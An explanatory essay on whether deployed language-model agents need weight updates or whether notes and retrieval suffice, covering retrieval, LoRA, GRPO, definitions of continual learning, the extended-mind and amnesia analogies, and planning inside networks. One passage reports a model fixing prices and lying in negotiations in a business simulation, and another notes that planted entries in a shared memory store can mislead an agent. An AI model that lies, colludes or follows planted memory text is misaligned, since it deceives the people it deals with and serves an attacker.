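# Do language-model agents need to keep learning after deployment, or is memory retrieval enough for long-term planning and agency?

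## How a deployed language model carries experience forward

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text. Training sets the numbers inside the network, and in normal use those numbers do not change after release. Many companies now run such models as agents, using software that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools such as a database or a code editor, and feeds the results back to it. An agent may work for the same firm for weeks and come across facts about that firm that were not in its training text. Researchers disagree about whether written notes and a good search over them are enough to keep those facts, or whether the network itself has to go on changing.

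An agent that answers questions about a retailer's sales might learn on Monday that the company's database stores prices in cents. If someone asks on Friday for the average value of an order and the agent treats the stored figures as dollars, its answer will be 100 times too high.

### Weights and context

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A whole answer is many repetitions of this step, so the probability of an answer y to an input x is a product of one term per token:

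P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

After the words "this database stores prices in", a model might give "dollars" a probability of 60% and "cents" 15%.

The model's weights and its context determine those probabilities. The weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network influences the next. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The context is all the text the model receives at that moment, including instructions, the question, earlier turns of the conversation, and the output of any tools. Its maximum length is called the context window. GPT-3's was 2,048 tokens. *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article in Transformer, gives a figure of one to two million for several recent models.

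Changing the context alone can improve a model's answers. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put worked examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, before the question without changing the model's weights. They called this in-context learning. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with the larger set. The researchers left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises a pattern from training, and much of the later dispute depends on the answer.

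*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) writes a model's behaviour as π_θ(· | c). The policy π assigns a probability to each possible output, θ is the full set of weights, c is the context, and the dot stands for any possible output. With the network's design fixed, the model's behaviour depends only on θ and c. Monday's experience can therefore change what the model does on Friday only if Friday's context includes something about cents or training in between has changed θ.

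There seems to be a third way, which is to change the software around the model. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey, call this software the harness and count memory stores, libraries of reusable skills and interaction rules as parts of it. Suppose that on Monday the agent saves a small script that divides every price by 100 before a query result comes back. Friday's answer will be right, and no note about cents appears anywhere. But the script works by changing the figures that the model reads, so it is still a change to c. (A script that corrected the answer after the model had written it would improve the system as a whole and leave the model's own behaviour exactly where it was.)

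### The agent loop

On Monday morning the context holds instructions, a description of the database tool and a question about the average value of an order. The model reads this and outputs a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The software around the model runs the query, adds the result, 5,320, to the context and calls the model again.

An average order of $5,320 is implausible for a shop that sells T-shirts, and the model next sends a second query, for the price of one shirt. The database returns 1999. The model then fetches the shop's web page, which lists the same shirt at $19.99. With all of this in its context, the model answers $53.20. Finally, it writes a line to a file: "The price column in the orders table is in cents; divide by 100."

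The agent repeatedly reads, acts, observes and sometimes writes a note. Each pass is ordinary next-token prediction over a longer context, and the weights don't change. Experiments use much the same setup. In one of the four environments that Mirtaheri and colleagues built, an agent works through 44 tasks, each of which involves repairing faulty SQL for the same financial database. It may query the database before it submits a repair. Such tasks share a structure, so an agent that has found out how the database is organised can complete later ones with far fewer queries.

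The discovery stays in the model's context for the rest of Monday's session, so a follow-up question about refunds will probably come out right. The software starts the next session with a fresh context. As Transformer explains, telling a model in a chat that it did a good job has no effect on its weights, and a chatbot that seems to remember its user is drawing on a separate database of saved text. Without the note, the agent therefore starts Friday's session without Monday's discovery. It may rediscover the cents after a few extra queries, or it may report $5,320.

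### Store, search, insert

The note helps only if it gets back into the context. The software can paste a single note in at the start of every session, but thousands of notes fill the context window or bury the useful line among useless ones, so the system has to select which notes to include. The standard method is retrieval-augmented generation, which *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced for questions that need facts from an encyclopedia.

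They began with the store. They cut a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 into 21 million passages of 100 words, and a neural network turned each passage z into an embedding d(z), a list of numbers that stands for its content. For the search, a second network turned the question x into a list q(x) of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score, and the probability of choosing a passage rises with that score:

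p(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

The system kept the best five or ten passages and joined their text to the question. A language model then wrote the answer from the combined text.

The same cycle carries the retailer's fact from Monday to Friday. On Monday the software saves the note together with its embedding. On Friday it computes an embedding for the new question and scores it against every saved note. The note about cents scores near the top, so the software places it ahead of the question. The model reads both and outputs a query that divides by 100. θ is unchanged, and c is one line longer than it would have been without the note.

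Each step can fail. The agent may never have written the note. Friday's question may be about "margins" and match poorly with a note about a "price column". Or the note may be added to the context but have no effect on the query.

When the cycle works, the answer depends heavily on the stored text. Lewis and colleagues built a second store from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018. The system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 store and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 store, but only 12% and 4% with the stores swapped. It was not retrained between runs. However, a name that one passage states outright is about the easiest kind of experience to carry forward, and Lewis and colleagues had already trained both the question encoder and the answering model to work with retrieved passages. Some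 answers also came from the model's weights. On another set of questions, the system was right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer.

The Wikipedia store was read-only. Hou and colleagues describe how such systems have since grown into long-term memories that agents also write to, across sessions and tasks. A cruder option, raw replay, skips the search and puts whole past attempts back into the context. In one version that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested, the system drops the oldest attempts when space runs out. With raw replay, Friday's agent would see all of Monday's transcript, including the suspicious 5,320 and the check against the web page, while the note contains only the conclusion. The transcript has more detail, but it takes up far more of the window, and the model has to process all of it again each time.

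### Changing the weights

The other route is to train the model until it outputs "cents" on Friday with no note in the context. In fine-tuning, someone prepares pairs of inputs and desired outputs, such as the question "In what unit does the orders table store prices?" and the answer "Cents". For every weight, the training program calculates how much a small increase would raise or lower the probability of the desired tokens. Together, these slopes form the gradient. The program then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that raises the probability, and repeats this over many examples. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes this as changing the weights from Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ to maximise the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) over all desired tokens, where y₍<ₜ₎ means the tokens of the answer before token t. The probability of "cents" might rise from 15% to 95%, and it stays there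 in every later session. But the model uses the same weights for every other task, so an update that improves its performance on one task can worsen it on others.

Full fine-tuning produces a new copy of every weight, which for GPT-3 means a 350-gigabyte file per customer. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids this by leaving each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adding a correction BA, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one. The layer computes with W₀ + BA, and training changes only B and A. A square matrix in GPT-3 with 12,288 rows has about 151 million entries; if B has four columns and A four rows, the two together have about 98,000. B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. With corrections of this size on two kinds of matrix, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The correction, called an adapter,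 is also easy to remove, because subtracting BA restores W₀. The retailer could have its own adapter while the underlying model stays the same for everyone else. Google's Vertex AI platform already lets customers adjust Gemini models this way, according to Transformer.

Fine-tuning needs somebody to supply the right answer, but reinforcement learning needs only a score. The agent attempts a task, a program or a person assigns a reward, and training makes the tokens of good attempts more probable. Mirtaheri and colleagues used a variant called GRPO to update a LoRA adapter. In GRPO, the agent attempts the same task several times (16 in their experiments), and the method compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts at the order question divide by 100 and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the four good attempts are 0.75 above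 it and training makes them more probable. The rest are 0.25 below it and become less probable. Over many rounds, dividing by 100 becomes the usual behaviour. If all 16 attempts make the same mistake, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

Someone has to collect the attempts or write the examples, run the training and install the result before it can help the agent with later tasks. None of this happens automatically when the agent has a useful experience.

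### From 2020 to 2026

In-context learning and retrieval-augmented generation, the two methods that work through the context, were both named in papers from May 2020. LoRA followed in June 2021. For several years the choice between context and weights was mostly an engineering matter of cost and accuracy.

Whether language models need to keep learning after deployment became a public dispute on 2 June 2025, when Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) published an essay by its host, Dwarkesh Patel, on why he expected human-level AI to take longer than many researchers at the leading companies did. His main reason was that models do not improve with practice. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in effect replied to him in August, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sided with Patel in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview released on 25 November. In February 2026 Patel interviewed Amodei, and one chapter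 of the conversation was titled "Is continual learning necessary?"

Controlled comparisons appeared in 2026, testing the same model on the same tasks with its experience in context, in weights or in both. For example, Mirtaheri and colleagues raised a small model's average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4% through context alone, and to 51.6% when they also trained its weights with GRPO.

Opinions differ on what each route can achieve. Patel holds that a written summary cannot capture what a worker picks up by practice, so models will not do the work of employees until they can learn on the job. A stricter view is that a model can understand a really new set of concepts only if its weights change, however good the notes in its context. Amodei has said there is some evidence that continual learning is less difficult than it seems. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer,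 goes further and expects continued scaling of present systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Mirtaheri and colleagues conclude from their experiments that researchers should study context and weight updates together, because training can improve how an agent uses the experience in its context.

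## What counts as continual learning, planning and agency

Researchers may disagree about whether deployed agents already learn continually, even with the same system in mind, because at least four definitions of continual learning are in use. For example, the retailer's agent saved a note about cents on Monday and used it on Friday, and whether that was continual learning depends on the definition.

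### Four definitions

In the broad sense, an agent learns continually if experience during deployment changes it in a lasting way that improves its later work. The change can be in the model's weights, a file of notes, a library of tools or the software that calls the model. The retailer's agent meets this definition, as does any coding agent that keeps a file of useful advice about a project and reads it at the start of each session. Because the definition is easy to meet, people who use it tend to ask also how much an agent learns from each experience, how long the lesson lasts, and whether older abilities suffer.

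In the narrow sense, the improvement has to be in the weights, so the retailer's agent doesn't qualify, however useful its note turns out to be. This sense is closer to the older meaning. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a paper led from UC Berkeley, reports that researchers traditionally defined continual learning as preventing catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its ability at task A while it trains on task B.

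The Berkeley-led team considers the traditional definition incomplete and proposes "increasing competence as the world changes". An agent may meet a new kind of work, or the work may stay the same while the facts behind it change. If the retailer switches its database from cents to dollars in March, an agent that still follows its old note will wrongly report an average order of 53 cents, even though it remembers the note perfectly. When trends are slow, the agent should instead keep what holds from year to year and ignore the noise of any single year.

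The team puts this into a form that covers every method. An agent passes through a series of stages, and after stage k an update rule U may change it:

A_k = U_k(A_{k−1}, D_k)

A is the whole agent, including its weights, instructions and memory, and D_k is the data of stage k. The rule may train the weights, edit the prompt, write to an outside store or do nothing, and it is judged by whether the agent's scores go up.

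The strictest definition of continual learning concerns what an agent can learn, regardless of where it is stored. The standard examples are a program that starts with random weights and becomes expert at a game by playing it, and a person who spends 20 years in a profession. Such learners acquire new concepts as well as new information, and each thing they learn can support the next, all the way from beginner to expert. They can also discover things nobody has shown them, as the game program does when it improves without expert games to copy. People who use the term this way generally also predict that a network with fixed weights cannot do these things, but one that did would meet the definition.

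*Continual Learning*, an essay on what current AI lacks, makes a similar distinction between storing experiences and learning from them. A good memory would be enough for an agent that already had every skill it needed. The essay's example of a failure to store experiences is a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week. A robot that logged every watering for a year but never worked out that it was overwatering the fern would be storing experiences without learning from them.

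### Planning within a task and improvement across tasks

Agency means choosing actions towards a goal over many steps and revising them as results come in. Planning is the part of agency in which the agent works out, before acting, which sequence of steps would reach the goal and what each step would probably lead to. The retailer's agent showed at least a little of both on Monday, when it ran two more checks on an implausible result before answering. Its weights were fixed, and it had no notes from earlier sessions.

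Planning and learning can each occur without the other. A chess program with fixed settings can search millions of positions before each move and still play no better in its thousandth game than in its first. A spam filter can improve with each message its user marks without planning anything.

Improvement across tasks therefore needs its own measurement, the gain, which is how much better an agent does with its past experience than the same agent does without it. A high score alone is no evidence of learning, since a strong model may do well at the first attempt. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* measures something very close to this under the name of forward transfer. Let R_{i,j} be the agent's accuracy on stage j after it has been through stage i, with R_{0,j} for the agent before any updates. Over K stages,

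forward transfer = [ (R_{1,2} − R_{0,2}) + … + (R_{K−1,K} − R_{0,K}) ] / (K − 1)

Suppose an inexperienced agent gets 40% on stage 2 and 30% on stage 3. After stage 1 it gets 50% on stage 2, and after stage 2 it gets 36% on stage 3. The differences are 10 and 6 points, so forward transfer, their average, is 8 points. Backward transfer is the agent's final accuracy on each earlier stage minus its accuracy on that stage just after completing it. A negative value means the agent has forgotten something.

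Very long tasks blur the distinction. Suppose the retailer asks its agent to raise repeat purchases over six months. Everything the agent finds out along the way, such as which customers respond to discounts, which column is in cents and which manager has to approve a mailing, is formally progress within a single task. A person in the same position would say she had learned the job. If all six months fitted into one context, the agent could draw on everything it had found out without notes or training. It would lose those lessons when the task ended, but it would no longer need them for that task.

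The Berkeley-led experiments have the same ambiguity. The team built chains of actions in a web mail program, such as creating a label, renaming it, and then applying the renamed label to a particular email. A separate program checks the state of the mailbox after every step, and the agent keeps the entire conversation in its context. The paper treats these chains as its most realistic case of continual learning, but one could equally call each chain a short task, because the label's new name is part of the mailbox's current state, which the agent needs to know for the next step.

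A written playbook that the team distilled from earlier attempts is a clearer case of learning. It raised the share of three-step chains completed by Qwen-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights, from 32.4% to 46.5%. So the agent had learned something about the mail program, but its success rate on ten-step chains stayed close to zero.

Evaluators can measure gain even within one long task by interrupting it. In month four, the retailer could give one copy of its agent a new assignment along with everything the agent has gathered so far, and give a second copy the same assignment without that material. The gain is the difference between their results.

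### What "necessary" can mean

Patel and Amodei disagree about whether continual learning is necessary. Calling it "necessary" could mean any of four claims, which require different evidence. Let S(θ, c) be the average score of a model with weights θ and context c on future tasks, and let s be the target score.

Weight updates are necessary in principle if S(θ, c) stays below s for all weights that a developer could have fixed in advance and all contexts that fit in the window. This is a very strong claim, because a single success at the task with fixed weights would refute it, while no number of failures by existing models would prove it. It is interesting only for experience that nobody could have foreseen, because otherwise the developer could have trained the lesson in beforehand. Ordinary computers give some reason to doubt the claim, since installing a program lets a machine do something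 new without changing its processor. However, a trained language model may not be able to use text as flexibly as a processor uses a program.

The claim about today's models is much weaker. Here θ is one released model and c is whatever its memory software assembles. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompt-based methods alone are insufficient in most of the settings it tested. But nearly all of its comparisons use Qwen3-8B, a small model, with its reasoning mode switched off, and the team warns that larger models or reasoning models may behave differently. Even sound evidence of this kind can be out of date a year later.

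Whether retrieval works is a separate question from what it costs. Suppose that replaying 200,000 tokens of old transcripts for each question makes the retailer's agent as good as training would. At 1,000 questions a day, the model has to process 200 million extra tokens daily, so the company might prefer to train an adapter even though the transcripts work. But if the agent only needs one line about cents, a training run would be wasteful.

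Lastly, people have different targets in mind. Patel's argument is about doing the work of an employee, so his target s is the performance of a person with months of practice. The SQL repairs that Mirtaheri and colleagues used set a much lower target. Notes could be enough for those repairs but not for an employee's job. Even among people who want human-level work, "necessary" could mean that weight updates are needed in principle, only for current models, or only to save money. Much of the dispute is easier to follow when speakers say which of these they mean.

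### Cases that strain the definitions

A user tells an agent that her favourite colour is green. The software saves this in a database and retrieves it months later when she asks for help choosing curtains. Under the broad definition the agent has learned something, but under the narrow one it has only kept track of information. The saved record makes the agent slightly more competent, and if she changes her mind, the software can replace "green" with "blue" without altering any other record. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* found this kind of selective correction hard for several methods that train weights.

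Textbooks seem to count as knowledge only for someone who can understand them, criticise them and add to them. A database might one day hold the contents of a thousand textbooks that nobody has yet written, and it would be odd to deny that this is knowledge if the model could use them in that way. Whether a fixed model can do so with an unfamiliar textbook in its context is an empirical question, which calling the database's contents "information" does not settle.

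In the next case, the retailer's agent runs for six months before the company replaces the underlying model with a newer release and keeps the file of notes. If "the agent" means the whole system, it has kept what it learned, but if it means the model, the new one has learned nothing from those six months and is only reading notes the old one wrote. The new model's weights are different, but the retailer's experience did not cause the difference, so it does not count as learning under the narrow definition. The sensible test is to run the new model with and without the notes, since a comparison with the old model would mix the effect of the notes with the effect of the upgrade. Notes have a practical advantage here because the new model can still use them, whereas a LoRA adapter made for the old model will generally be useless with the new one.

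It is less clear what counts as continual learning if the developer trains the new release on transcripts from the old one. Experience from deployment then reaches the weights, but months later and in a different model. Most people would call this retraining, though it is hard to say how short the interval would have to be before they called it continual learning.

In the last case, a model's weights change but it learns nothing lasting. In-place test-time training, one of the methods in the Berkeley-led comparison, adjusts some of the model's weights for each input and resets them before the next. Because nothing carries over, the method meets neither the broad definition nor the narrow one. In one experiment, the team trained models on company filings from successive years to predict whether the share price would rise or fall in the following 30 days. The accuracy of the method with resets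 averaged 46.9% and stayed close to the untrained model's throughout. The team expected this, having included the method to see what a weight change does when nothing accumulates.

### Otto's notebook

Philosophers debated whether outside notes can be part of a mind long before language models existed. The best-known example is in *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the same exhibition, recalls the address and walks there too. We would normally say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions as her memory guides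 hers. They add that excluding the notebook merely because it is outside his head would assume the very point in dispute.

Clark and Chalmers add a twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but whose notebook lists the museum on 51st Street, so he walks there. Two copies of a language model with the same θ but different notes can differ in the same way, with one outputting an average order of $53.20 and the other $5,320. If Clark and Chalmers are right, the difference in notes can be a difference in belief, or in whatever corresponds to belief in a model.

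Not every piece of paper qualifies. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

They regard the last as arguable, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever having consciously accepted them.

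An agent's notes meet these conditions unevenly. If the software searches the notes before every answer, the agent consults them more regularly than Otto consults his notebook. If the model chooses when to search, it may often answer without looking, which Clark and Chalmers say weakens the case for counting the notes as beliefs. They also imagine a woman called Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain, and still credit her with a belief as long as she can retrieve it. They are less sure about someone who struggles to retrieve a belief and only sometimes succeeds. A note that the search often misses is probably closer to this second case.

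Trust is the most awkward condition. A model may ignore the right note in its context when it answers, which Otto never does. But an agent that accepts every retrieved line will also accept lines an attacker has planted. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto believes what a tamperer has written in his notebook, and they decline to give a general answer. The question matters in practice for an agent that reads web pages and writes to a shared store.

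The example is good evidence against treating the location of a memory as important in itself. Outside resources are not always slower, either. Clark and Chalmers report that rotating a Tetris shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Anyone who insists on weights therefore needs to explain what weights can do that notes cannot. But the museum's address is a fact that fits on one line, and Otto's ability to read, walk and find his way around New York is still in his head. The example doesn't show that a notebook could have given him those abilities. It therefore supports the broad definition over the narrow one but barely affects the strict one.

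### The comparison with amnesia

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on weight-based learning, compares current AI systems with people who have anterograde amnesia. These patients keep many old memories and can follow a conversation, but they cannot form new memories of events, so they rely on diaries and whiteboards. This popular comparison captures what happens when a session ends, but it is misleading for an agent with notes. The most famous patient, Henry Molaison, could learn new motor skills but could not remember new events, which is roughly the opposite of what such an agent can do.

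That patient, known as H.M., had severe epilepsy, and surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Afterwards he could not recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while watching only in a mirror. He improved over three days, though each day he did not remember having done it before. Valtonen, Gregory and colleagues (2014) write in *New Learning of Music after Bilateral Medial Temporal Lobe Damage* that damage to the hippocampus generally impairs new memories for facts and events but spares the learning of simple motor tasks. They describe it as unresolved whether this holds for something as complicated as playing music.

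The amnesic patient H.M. improved with practice even though he couldn't remember practicing. A fixed-weight agent with stored notes can retrieve a full account of 30 earlier attempts at a task, but its network hasn't changed, so it is more skilled than it was on the first attempt only as far as it can use that text. A fixed-weight model without notes has neither the record nor any gain in skill.

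Even in H.M., though, skill and factual knowledge are hard to separate. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that he received spoken instructions every time he did the mirror task, which he could use while he worked but then forgot. His performance on the third day therefore combined what his brain had retained with facts that somebody had to supply again, much as software puts the same instructions back into a model's context at the start of every session.

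*Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, a review, lists the amnesic patient H.M. among many patients with severe impairments in thinking about the future, which might also suggest that an agent without lasting memory cannot plan. When someone asked H.M. in 1992 what he would do the next day, he answered "whatever is beneficial". However, the evidence about him is anecdotal, and nobody published a formal study of his ability to think about the future, according to *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* (Mullally and Maguire, 2014).

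Better evidence comes from *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2007). The researchers asked five patients and ten healthy people to imagine scenes such as a beach or a museum, and events in their own future. On a scale of richness from 0 to 60, the patients averaged 27.5 and the healthy people 45.1. The patients had a reminder of the scenario in front of them, and the examiner checked that they had not lost track of it. When the researchers gave one patient pictures, sounds and smells that fitted the scene, his score did not improve. They concluded that the hippocampus helps bind details into a coherent space, and that its loss damages both memory and imagination.

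Other groups disagree. *Role of the hippocampus in remembering the past and imagining the future* (Squire, van der Horst and colleagues, 2010) reports that six patients could still imagine future events. In *Sparing of spatial mental imagery in patients with hippocampal lesions*, patients did as well as healthy people on four tests of spatial imagery but then had trouble remembering the materials. In *Autobiographical memory, future imagining, and the medial temporal lobe* (2016), patients who went off on a tangent had difficulty getting back to their story. When the experimenter asked supportive questions to keep them on track, everyone produced more detail, and the patients' accounts of the distant past reached normal levels. That paper attributes any trouble imagining the future to forgetting partway through the story, and suggests that the studies conflict because their patients had brain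 damage of different location and extent. Mullally and Maguire object that the patients in one study that found no deficit had only mild memory problems and were not really amnesic.

The dispute is unresolved and the groups of patients are tiny, but neither side's account justifies inferring an inability to plan from amnesia. If Hassabis and colleagues are right, the patients struggle to imagine scenes mainly because they have lost a mechanism for building them, rather than because they lack memories. One of their five patients, P01, had dense amnesia and imagined scenes normally. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, compared him with Jon, another patient who had lost half the volume of both hippocampi, and found that the remaining tissue was active in both men. If the other side is right, the patients mainly need help keeping track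 of what they are doing, and a written plan in a model's context provides that kind of help. Picturing a beach is also a very different task from choosing a sequence of database queries, so tests on models are needed to determine whether a fixed-weight model can plan.

### The cases side by side

For Otto and H.M., lasting changes in the brain take the place of changes in the weights.

| Case | Broad: lasting improvement, stored anywhere | Narrow: stored in the weights | Competence rises as the world changes | Strict: new concepts, open-ended, self-discovered |
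| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favourite colour in a database | Yes | No | Slightly, if the record is kept current | No |
| Note that prices are in cents | Yes | No | Yes, until the unit changes and the note does not | No |
| Notes inherited by a new model version | Yes for the whole system, doubtful for the model | No | Yes, if the new model does better with them than without | Only if the model can build on them |
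| Weights updated for one input, then reset | No | No | No | No |
| Adapter trained nightly on the shop's transcripts | Yes, if later work improves | Yes, if later work improves | Yes, if training keeps up with the changes | Unclear |
| Six-month task in one unbroken context | Yes, for as long as the task lasts | No | Yes, if later work improves | Disputed |
| Program that goes on learning a game by playing it | Yes | Yes | Skill rises, but the game stays the same | Yes |
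| Otto's notebook | Yes | No | Yes, if he corrects old entries | No |
| H.M.'s mirror drawing | Yes | Yes | Skill rises, but the task stays the same | No |

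## The argument that agency comes from pretraining

Companies set a model's weights in two stages before release. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of books, web pages, forum discussions and code. In post-training, the company adjusts the weights further so that the model answers requests helpfully and completes tasks. Some researchers think that pretraining already produces the ability to pursue goals. Their argument runs as follows:

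1. People with beliefs and goals wrote most of the training text, and predicting it well requires modelling those beliefs and goals.
2. A network that has learned to do this can produce the behaviour of such an agent when the prompt calls for it.
3. The text so far carries enough state to keep that agent going from step to step.
4. So goal-directed behaviour needs no learning after pretraining.

Much of this argument comes from *Simulators* (janus, 2022), a pseudonymous researcher's essay on what kind of thing GPT-3 is. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, is the newest full statement of a related view, but it is more cautious about the conclusion.

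### Predicting an author

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrated the first premise with an artificial encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article is a list of ten statements by one unnamed author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small network to predict them. When the network generated articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. A simple classifier could identify the type of author 98% of the time from the network's internal activity at the fifth token.

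Nobody had told the network that there were types of author, but good prediction depends on them. With a standing for the type of author,

P(next statement | text) = Σₐ P(a | text) · P(next statement | a)

so a network that gets the left-hand side right needs something equivalent to P(a | text). Suppose that each statement is one token and that the two sets of beliefs are equally large and share nothing. An article that opens with a statement from A's set has a 2/3 chance of coming from an A-type author and a 1/3 chance of coming from an O-type one, who draws on that set only half the time. After five such statements the odds are 32 to 1. A perfect reasoner who guessed the likelier type after five statements would be right 97.9% of the time, so the network's internal activity contained almost everything there was to know about the author.

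The network also used this information. When Andreas set its starting state to the average for A-type articles, 89% of what it generated was A-type. He reports a similar result from a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on real text, 82 million Amazon reviews. The activity of a single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and forcing that unit high or low changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote.

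It is still too strong to say that predicting text requires modeling its author. Much text can be predicted without any such model, and *Simulators* gives the example of the year in a timestamp. Andreas claims only that language models sometimes infer approximate and partial versions of an author's beliefs and goals. He quotes a contradictory GPT-3 output in which someone never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also ate it throughout childhood because she always made it. The rest of the argument still works if models infer authors' beliefs and goals often enough and well enough.

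### Modelling an agent and being one

A network that predicts what agents write need not be an agent itself, and most defenders of the argument agree. *Simulators* distinguishes the simulator, which is the trained network, from its simulacra, the characters and processes in the text it generates. A character's wrong answer is not necessarily the network's failure, just as a student's wrong answer in an exam is not a failure of the laws of physics that govern the student. On this view the network has no goal of its own, because a different prompt would make it produce an agent with the opposite goal. Andreas also denies that his network as a whole is an agent, because it contradicts itself from one article to the next.

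But the distinction matters less if agency means choosing and revising actions, because a good enough prediction of an agent's next action can then be used as the action itself. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, because a storm acts through wind and water and the simulation produces only numbers. An analyst, however, acts largely through text. If a model predicts the query that a careful analyst would send next, the software sends that query and the database runs it. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, and it colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. It would make no difference to a customer whether the network or a character was responsible.

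There is also some evidence that pretrained models can do this without further training. Marks and colleagues recount that in 2021 Askell and colleagues turned a pretrained model into a basic assistant by placing fourteen sample conversations in its context.

The remaining difficulty is quality. A predictor outputs what is probable, which may be well short of the best it could do. A pretrained model that has seen thousands of forum posts by analysts who never checked their units will often leave the units unchecked too. The prompt can help by describing a more careful analyst, but the simulated agent can be no more capable than the model allows. (Whether a predictor can imitate someone who keeps improving with practice is a separate and harder question.)

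### Planning ahead inside the network

A model could produce plausible actions one after another without planning ahead. Rhyming verse is a convenient way to check whether it plans, because the earlier words in a line have to lead up to the rhyme at the end.

In Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They used a second network to break the model's internal activity into features, each responding to roughly one concept, and traced the features that led to the last word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline token, before the model had output any of the second line.

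They then altered these features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the words in the middle of the line to ones that could lead to "habit". In another test, they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", at one token at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the newline. They also injected words into 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended with the injected word. For example, a poem about moonlight now ended "Upon the meadow's verdant green". However, they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed some, or the model doesn't always plan.

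Results from later work on open models are much less uniform. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a word causes it to output that word later and also shapes the words in between. They found simple cases that meet both conditions in Qwen-3 models. For example, to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to choose "an" before it outputs "accountant". The model with 14 billion weights got "an" right in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always output "a". Switching off the features for the coming noun made "an" less likely.

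Couplets were harder for the models. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified the features for a different rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to that rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. These models seem to do little planning for the end of the second line when they begin it. Near the end, they use the first line to find the rhyming sound.

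Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished the information a network contains from the information it uses. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the newline. They then replaced that activity, one layer at a time, with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of lines took the other poem's rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did, and only replacing the activity at the last word of the first line had much effect. By their account, Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, also found that most open models with up to 30 billion weights keep relying on that word.

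Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the effect in four much smaller models (0.6 to 2.6 billion weights) with no post-training. Replacing all the activity at the newline changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. When he instead injected a rhyme word there, the model nearly always output it as the first word of the new line, and the rhyme didn't change. He thinks this limits where the Claude result applies but doesn't refute it, partly because he had to find the features by a different method.

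At least some networks plan a line of verse ahead with fixed weights. Size alone doesn't explain which ones, since a Gemma model with 27 billion weights does it and a Llama model with 70 billion apparently doesn't. These open models are small by the standards of late 2026. The clearest positive case, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had been through post-training, so it is poor evidence about pretraining alone.

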